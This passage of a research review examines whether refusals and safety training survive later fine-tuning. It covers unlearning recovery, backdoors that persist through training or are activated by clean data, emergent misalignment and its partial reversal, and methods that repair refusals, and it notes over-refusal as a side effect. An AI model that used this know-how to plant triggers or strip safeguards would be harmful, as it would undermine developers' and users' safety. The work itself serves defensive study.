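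Facts can survive even machine unlearning, which is training that aims to delete chosen knowledge from a model, such as information that would help somebody make a weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied the logic of the recovery test to three unlearning methods. They retrained each model on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested it on other deleted facts that could not be worked out from the first set. For facts from pretraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

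The result was different for random birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. One method again left most of them recoverable, but with the other two, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the original model's. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, not far above guessing on multiple-choice questions, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger also deliberately hid some birthdays while keeping them in the weights, and their test raised accuracy on those from 35% to 83%. They therefore checked their test on both facts that were certainly present and facts that were certainly absent, which nobody has done for refusals.

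Safety training is fine-tuning, so the difference between facts learned in pretraining and facts learned in fine-tuning matters here. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images, offers an explanation: fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, while pretrained facts are entangled with much else the model knows. Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment doesn't show that fine-tuned learning lasts, because the facts that survived there came from pretraining. If refusals behave like the random birthdays, harmful knowledge should survive safety training more reliably than refusals survive later training. But unlearning targets chosen facts directly, unlike benign fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

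Unlearned knowledge can also return without any training on related facts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that training on ordinary web text restored models' performance on biology questions, usually quickly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that forgotten content came back after fine-tuning on separate, benign data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that during such a recovery the weights moved partly back along the line they had followed during the erasure, which random drift would not explain. This is the nearest evidence to a real pull towards the earlier state, though it comes from unlearning rather than safety training.

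### Planted behaviour

Researchers can also plant an unwanted behaviour and test whether later training removes it. Such a behaviour, called a backdoor, appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing that some backdoors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

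Later fine-tuning can erase planted behaviour. In 115 experiments with Qwen3 8B, Huang, Puri and colleagues planted one behaviour and then fine-tuned the model on a second. The second round of fine-tuning alone erased the first behaviour about 56% of the time. Otherwise the first behaviour persisted or weakened, or its trigger began to set off the second behaviour instead. Training the model to drop the second behaviour then also removed nearly all of the first behaviours that remained.

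Even so, traces of the old trigger remained in the middle layers of one repaired model. Models can also learn to recognise a trigger without acting on it. Three models trained this way stopped acting on the trigger but still identified it every time, which resembles the separation between recognising harm and refusing.

Adding clean data can make a planted behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on "poisoned" examples that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, linked to a trigger. Trained on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When they added a large amount of similar but clean data, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. In an experiment with a harmful trait, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers with the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7% and left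 the rate with an ordinary prompt unchanged.

They explain this with a simple regression model. Let $a$ be how strongly the model associates the trait with the training task, and $b$ how strongly it associates the trait with the trigger. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determine only that $a + b = 1$. A model that settles near $a = 1$ does not show the trait in the test, because the test questions involve other tasks. The clean data contain the task without the trait, which forces $a$ to 0 and leaves $b = 1$.

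This effect differs from the suppression of pretrained behaviour, because there was no visible behaviour for the clean data to hide. But it undermines the assumption that good training data simply dilute bad data. A developer could train a model on a suspicious dataset alone and find no problem, then add that dataset to a larger clean one and get a backdoor.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

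Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it occurred consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping training earlier usually prevented it.

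Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They began with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. (A summary table in the paper gives the number of examples as 200.) An equally short run on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%.

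Wang and colleagues found that the reversal was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from another field mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading and do less to undo the original misbehaviour.

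Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what misbehaviour remained after much more retraining. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it looked aligned on the standard questions. When they worded the prompts to resemble the original coding data, 0.41% of its answers (about 10 in 2,400) were still misaligned, compared with none from GPT-4o before any of this training. The retraining had removed nearly all of the visible misbehaviour, and what was left appeared mainly in contexts that standard tests leave out.

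The style of the training data can also make a reversal look easier than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model so well that it resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. It would be worth checking answer length in OpenAI's result too.

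The misbehaviour seems to draw on pretraining. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal representations into features and found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

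Narrow fine-tuning may therefore amplify something learned in pretraining, and benign training may suppress it again without removing it. Suppressing individual features is not a lasting fix. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking a chosen set of features limited the misalignment at first, but it returned by other routes with longer training.

This reversal does not clearly show that safety training survives. Supervised fine-tuning on incorrect data made a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment is not just the loss of safety training. Repairing both versions in the same way would show whether earlier safety training speeds up the repair.

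### What a passing safety score can show

A good score shows that a model rarely misbehaves on requests like those in the test, and a test with more requests can rule out lower rates of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured, a model would get a perfect score on a test with 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, about 12% of the time. Even this figure assumes that every request resembles the insecure-code data, and if none do, adding more requests of the same kind won't reveal the misbehaviour.

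The score is a much poorer guide to what the weights contain. When Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect examples into otherwise correct training data, the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A model can also pass because it never learned a behaviour, because training erased it, or because the behaviour is present but doesn't show. For dangerous knowledge, this last explanation is the most likely after ordinary safety training, which teaches a model when to refuse without trying to remove the knowledge.

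A recovery test with a suitable control gives better evidence of what remains, but a failed recovery doesn't prove that nothing remains. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could remain hidden in a different part of a model's weights, so retraining on some of the facts might not recover the rest.

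## Preventing the loss and repairing it

A developer can protect or restore a model's refusals without knowing whether fine-tuning hides safety training or erases it. Some methods change how the fine-tuning works, and others repair the model afterwards. Many come from continual learning, which tries to teach a network one task after another without catastrophic forgetting. The best methods keep the attack success rate (ASR) in the low single digits with only a small loss of performance on the new task. But few of the experiments check for over-refusal, and every method requires whoever does the fine-tuning to cooperate.

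### Protecting the old facts

Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on their biography model, which lost access to facts about the people in Task 0 while it learned about new people in Task 1.

| Method | Accuracy on old people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
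| Replay of generated questions | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting early weight changes | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

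Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, using the Fisher information matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the biography model, these estimates barely matched the places where the new weight changes diverged from the old ones, so EWC left the bottom layers poorly protected. Making the penalty ten times as strong lowered accuracy on both groups of people.

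Gradient projection blocks weight updates in a chosen direction. Zheng and colleagues averaged the direction of the early, damaging steps over ten runs and blocked that average. Because the direction varied considerably between runs, the average poorly predicted the direction in the next run. They also tried subtracting part of the early weight changes after training. This failed because no point along the training path works well for both tasks. The best compromise reached 31% accuracy on the people learned earlier, and accuracy on the new people fell to 96%.

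Replay of generated questions needs no stored data because the model writes its own examples of the old task. The model wrote 24,000 examples, but fewer than a fifth remained after the researchers removed malformed questions, duplicates, and questions or answers that matched nothing in the real data. The replayed examples consisted largely of facts the model had made up.

Freezing the bottom layers and the input embedding worked much better. The model then has to learn about the new people using the representations it already has. Freezing more layers gave more protection at first, but it slowed the learning of Task 1, and forgetting returned late in training. Zheng and colleagues therefore stopped training as soon as accuracy on the new people passed 99%. Even so, the model got more than half of the old questions wrong.

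Replaying real data worked best, and it also helped the model recall old facts that were not replayed. With a fifth of the old data in the mix, the model answered 77% of all the old questions correctly, so it must have answered at least 71% of those that were not replayed. Replay seems to preserve a general ability to recall the old facts. Raising the share to half added less than 4 points. Retraining on half the old data after Task 1 had restored 96% of the answers about people not included in that half, so repair was more effective here than prevention. However, that retraining may have made the model lose some of the new facts.

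Freezing six layers also preserved nearly all of Llama 2's refusals in the safety test, but Zheng and colleagues explicitly don't offer this as a defence against attacks. The ten training examples taught nothing useful, so the test didn't measure how much freezing would interfere with learning a real task. Their experiments teaching Llama 3 new facts in ten rounds give some evidence of this. Freezing six layers, as in the safety test, lowered its final accuracy on those facts from 62% to 51%, while freezing only the bottom layer, and only after the first round, raised it to 71%.

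### Smaller updates and flatter ground

LoRA limits what fine-tuning can change. In place of a full update to a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

$$W' = W + AB$$

$A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 4{,}000$ and $r = 8$, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. People mostly use LoRA because it takes less compute and memory, and any protection is a side effect.

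Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) updates all the weights but steers them towards flat regions of the loss landscape, away from anything like French's weight cliffs. Before each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The flat regions are those of the new task's loss, so reaching them does not necessarily make refusals more stable.

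Guo and colleagues tested both methods against full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The table gives results for the released Llama model and for the Llama and Qwen versions with 10,000 extra safety examples.

| Model | Training method | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| | LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
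| | ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama, extra safety | full | 59.6% | 67.6% | 27.6% |
| | LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.2% |
| | ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen, extra safety | full | 67.5% | 57.6% | 48.5% |
| | LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% | 70.5% |
| | ASAM | 24.5% | 34.2% | 62.8% |

LoRA protected against this loss far better than ASAM, but less well as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. Guo and colleagues explain this with two regimes. In the first, a few examples quickly disrupt the step from recognising harm to refusing, and both methods reduce the damage. In the second, small changes accumulate over thousands of examples until they overwhelm the protection.

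A simpler explanation for the LoRA figures is that LoRA may only slow the same process. A model that changes less per example should lose fewer refusals per example, but it may also learn less of the new task. Guo and colleagues report no score for the ordinary instructions, so the comparison can't show whether LoRA protects refusals or just slows learning. Most of Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs on general instructions still weakened refusals, so LoRA isn't a dependable safeguard under either explanation.

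The distinction between early and accumulated damage is more useful for planning a repair. A few safety examples restored refusals in both regimes, but they didn't restore the general knowledge that Llama had lost in long full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions had lost little of that knowledge, and repairing them left their other scores almost unchanged, whereas BoolQ scores dropped after some repairs of fully fine-tuned models. Someone who retests a model early can therefore repair its refusals before much other damage accumulates.

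### How much depends on the training settings

Some of the forgetting that researchers blame on fine-tuning comes from training settings chosen to gain the last point or two on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, software tool use and American bar exam questions. They repeated the training with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and tracked nine older abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around refusals.

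The settings that were best for chemistry alone raised the chemistry score by 36.8 points but lowered the score on older abilities by 8.5. A gentler combination of settings raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered the older score by only 1.4. On tool use, two combinations differed by about one point on the new task but by 9 points on the old ones. The pattern was the same in a model with 14 billion weights.

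Forgetting was harder to avoid on the bar exam, where the best compromise for ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. Self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers guided by a copy that has seen the worked solution, gained 18.5 points within the same limit. So careful settings removed most of the forgetting for two tasks, but on the bar exam learning still conflicted with retention. Zheng and colleagues' biography model looks more like the bar exam case, since a lower learning rate only delayed its collapse.

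Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't, so detecting the forgetting requires testing the old abilities directly. Three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A search that started with small batches needed only four training runs per task instead of 21, with no drop in performance on two tasks and a small drop on the bar exam.

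An average over nine abilities can hide a loss of safety, though. If refusals fell by 18 points while everything else held steady, the average would drop by just 2. Most of the losses occurred in tests that require a written response, a group that includes both safety tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. We would expect this pattern if models lose access to abilities more readily than they lose the abilities themselves, but Joshi and colleagues point out that confirming this would require testing the same ability in both formats.

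### Replaying safety examples

Refusals should be easier to protect by replay than birthdays, because one refusal can represent many others. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unforgotten Safety* with six continual learning methods. They safety-trained the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, classifying film reviews, or Python programming. The replay methods stored a number of safety examples equal to 5% of the new task's data.

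| Method | Replays safety data | ASR after mathematics | Mathematics score | ASR after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | no | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | no | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | no | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
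| Dark experience replay | yes | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | yes | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

Film reviews did much less damage, with an ASR of only 6.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Dark experience replay stores the safety-trained model's logits $z$ for each safety example $x$. During fine-tuning, it penalises the new model's logits $f_\theta(x)$ for drifting away from them:

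$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

The logits carry more information than the text of a refusal because they also record the probability the model assigned to every alternative. Refresh learning replays the examples themselves and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the final representations of the new task's examples, which keeps the whole model close to its starting point without using any safety examples. MagMax merges the weights after training by keeping the largest change made to each weight in any stage of training.

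A-GEM stores safety examples but uses them only to check the direction of each step. Let $g$ be the gradient on the new task and $g_s$ the gradient on the stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the new task would raise the loss on safety, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g^\top g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

With $g = (3, -1)$ and $g_s = (0, 1)$, the dot product is $-1$ and the corrected gradient is $(3, 0)$. A-GEM is a form of gradient projection, the approach that failed on the biographies. It probably did better because it recomputes the safety gradient throughout training, whereas Zheng and colleagues blocked one fixed direction averaged from earlier runs. EWC did badly in both studies. On programming, it prevented most of the damage to refusals but also cut the score on the new task by more than half.

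These methods require suitable safety data, which developers rarely publish, even when they release a model's weights. To work without published data, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model itself generate safety-related requests and answer them. They filter out poor or repetitive requests, use a second model to flag unsafe answers, and replace those answers with safer ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

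Fang and colleagues tried this on four chat models and five ordinary tasks. Compared with fine-tuning on the task alone, the method lowered the average share of harmful responses from 6.3% to 0.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 16.4% to 10.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point. The exception was Mistral, which lost 9 points on a test of pronoun resolution and 4 on medical questions.

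Generated replay failed on the biographies because the birthdays it invented were wrong. In safety training, an invented harmful request is still a good training example when paired with a refusal.

But much of the benefit comes from correcting the model's answers rather than replaying what it already knew. When its own unedited answers served as the safety data, Llama 3 gave harmful responses 5.9% of the time, barely better than with no safety data. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them lowered it to 0.6%. The replacements taught the model to refuse requests it had previously accepted, so for Llama this is closer to additional safety training than to preservation. OLMo 2's developers publish their data, so the generated examples can be compared directly with the originals. The rate was 0.5% with the generated examples and 0.6% with the originals, but it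 was only 0.95% without any safety data, so there was little damage for either to prevent.

Poor safety data can be worse than none. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public collection of requests and responses, raised Llama 3's harmful responses to 31.6%. Another public set, Aegis, helped three of the models but harmed OLMo 2. Using more data can also make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of generated data from 10% to 30% during mathematics training, Llama 3's harmful responses on one test rose from under 1% to 8%. They suspect that the extra data add noise, but they don't test this.

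### Putting old weights back

Anyone who still has the original model can repair a fine-tuned one by moving it part of the way back. The simplest version is to average the two. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, compute every weight of the merged model as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

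If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the merged weight is 0.62. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying nine values and keeping the one with the best score on the new task. The method involves no further training and uses no safety data.

On three chat models and four ordinary tasks, merging often brought the ASR close to its original level while maintaining or improving task performance. It also restored much of Llama 3's ability to follow precise instructions, which fine-tuning had damaged. Farn and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and only harmless training data. Merging can work only if refusals return before the new skill disappears. In the biography model, subtracting the early weight changes never brought back the old facts while the new ones remained, so the success of merging suggests that refusals and ordinary skills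 conflict less than two sets of facts do.

Averaging touches every weight. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restore only a few. They run 256 harmful requests through both models and average the representations about two-thirds of the way up the network. Then they calculate how each weight of the fine-tuned model would have to change to make its average match the original's. A fine-tuned weight $w_f$ goes back to its original value $w$ only if

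$$\text{gradient}(w_f)\cdot(w_f - w) > 0$$

Gradient descent moves a weight against its gradient, so this condition selects weights that would already move towards their old values. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the method resets it to 0.5 when the gradient is positive and leaves it at 0.7 when the gradient is negative. Each round restores at most 0.2% of the weights, those with the largest gradients, so no more than about 4% have been restored after 20 rounds. The repair stops early if performance on the new task falls by more than 5%.

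Yang and colleagues repaired 125 fine-tuned models. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and performance on the new tasks dropped by 2.9%. Most of the 33% came from models whose training data included harmful examples. Benign fine-tuning did hardly any damage in this study, so the averages provide little evidence about repairing it. The method also worked on Qwen 2.5 32B, and few repairs have been tried on models of that size.

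In the same study, retraining on refusals was less effective than restoring weights. This is hard to reconcile with *Safety at One Shot*, which reported full recovery from a single example after harmful fine-tuning, so quick recovery may not work everywhere. Correcting the representations while the model runs was worse still. For one model, it cut harmful answers from 56% to 20% but lowered the score on the new task from 94 to 87.

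Bach and colleagues' curvature-aware repair adjusts the weights instead of restoring old ones. It worked less well when the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answers. Merging could have the same weakness, because Farn and colleagues tested merged models only on direct requests.

Repairs that copy old weights aren't evidence of spurious forgetting, because the original model supplies the safety training again.

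### The price in refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the side effect that these studies measure least. Alssum and colleagues did measure it, in an experiment where a tenth of the training data was harmful, by giving the fine-tuned models harmless requests that look dangerous. Models trained with dark experience replay refused 9% to 16% of them, depending on the task, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with learning without forgetting refused only 1% to 3%, at a similarly low ASR. Replaying safety data therefore seems to increase over-refusal, even though half of the original safety training consisted of harmless look-alikes. However, the comparison leaves out the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, which may already have refused some of these requests.

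Yang and colleagues' repair could have the same side effect. Some repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, which the researchers attribute to the average representation of harmless requests moving closer to that of harmful ones. In Gemma 2B, the cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.81 to 0.97. This shift helps when the original model was too permissive, but it should also make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The study checks that repaired models still perform their tasks, but few requests to summarise a dialogue or write a database query are likely to look dangerous, so this check would probably not detect an increase in refusals.

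Most of these methods require little extra computation. Freezing and LoRA reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning. Replay adds 5% to 10% more data, and in Alssum and colleagues' mathematics runs, 50 stored safety examples protected refusals nearly as well as 250. Merging takes almost no computation beyond testing the candidates. Restoring selected weights takes more, because each round needs gradients for a large part of the network, but it is done once per model.

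### Who can apply a repair

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service keep the weights on their own machines. A customer uploads data and gets access to the resulting model, but the company controls the training. It can add its own safety data, use a training loss that protects the first tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues propose, and merge the fine-tuned model with the original. It can also test each model before the customer uses it and withhold any that fail.

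The company can't assume the customer is acting in good faith, and filtering the uploads isn't enough. Yang and colleagues tested five moderation systems on 1,500 harmful examples, and the best one caught 1,108. Fine-tuning on the remaining 392 still raised the rate of harmful answers to between about 25% and 50% in three of their five models. Some methods preserve safety much better than others when the data includes harmful examples. When 10% of the upload was harmful, learning without forgetting kept the ASR at 2.7%, but at 20% the ASR rose to 55.6%. Dark experience replay kept it below 5% even at 30%. For a company that doesn't know what its customers will upload, that robustness may justify some extra over-refusal.

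The company also knows less than the customer about the task. Yang and colleagues' safeguard against lost performance and Farn and colleagues' method for choosing $\lambda$ both need a reliable test of the new skill. Without one, the company may unknowingly damage the skill the customer paid for when it restores the model's refusals. Setting aside part of the uploaded data as a test would help when the customer is honest.

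With open weights, all of these decisions pass to whoever downloads the model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records has the original weights and can merge them with the fine-tuned ones in an afternoon, if it thinks to check for lost refusals. Someone who wants a model that answers everything has no reason to restore the refusals. The original developer can publish a repair method along with the weights but can't make anyone use it, and repairing one copy doesn't fix the others already in circulation. Repair alone also doesn't make the next round of fine-tuning safer, so whoever trains the repaired model further has to test it again.
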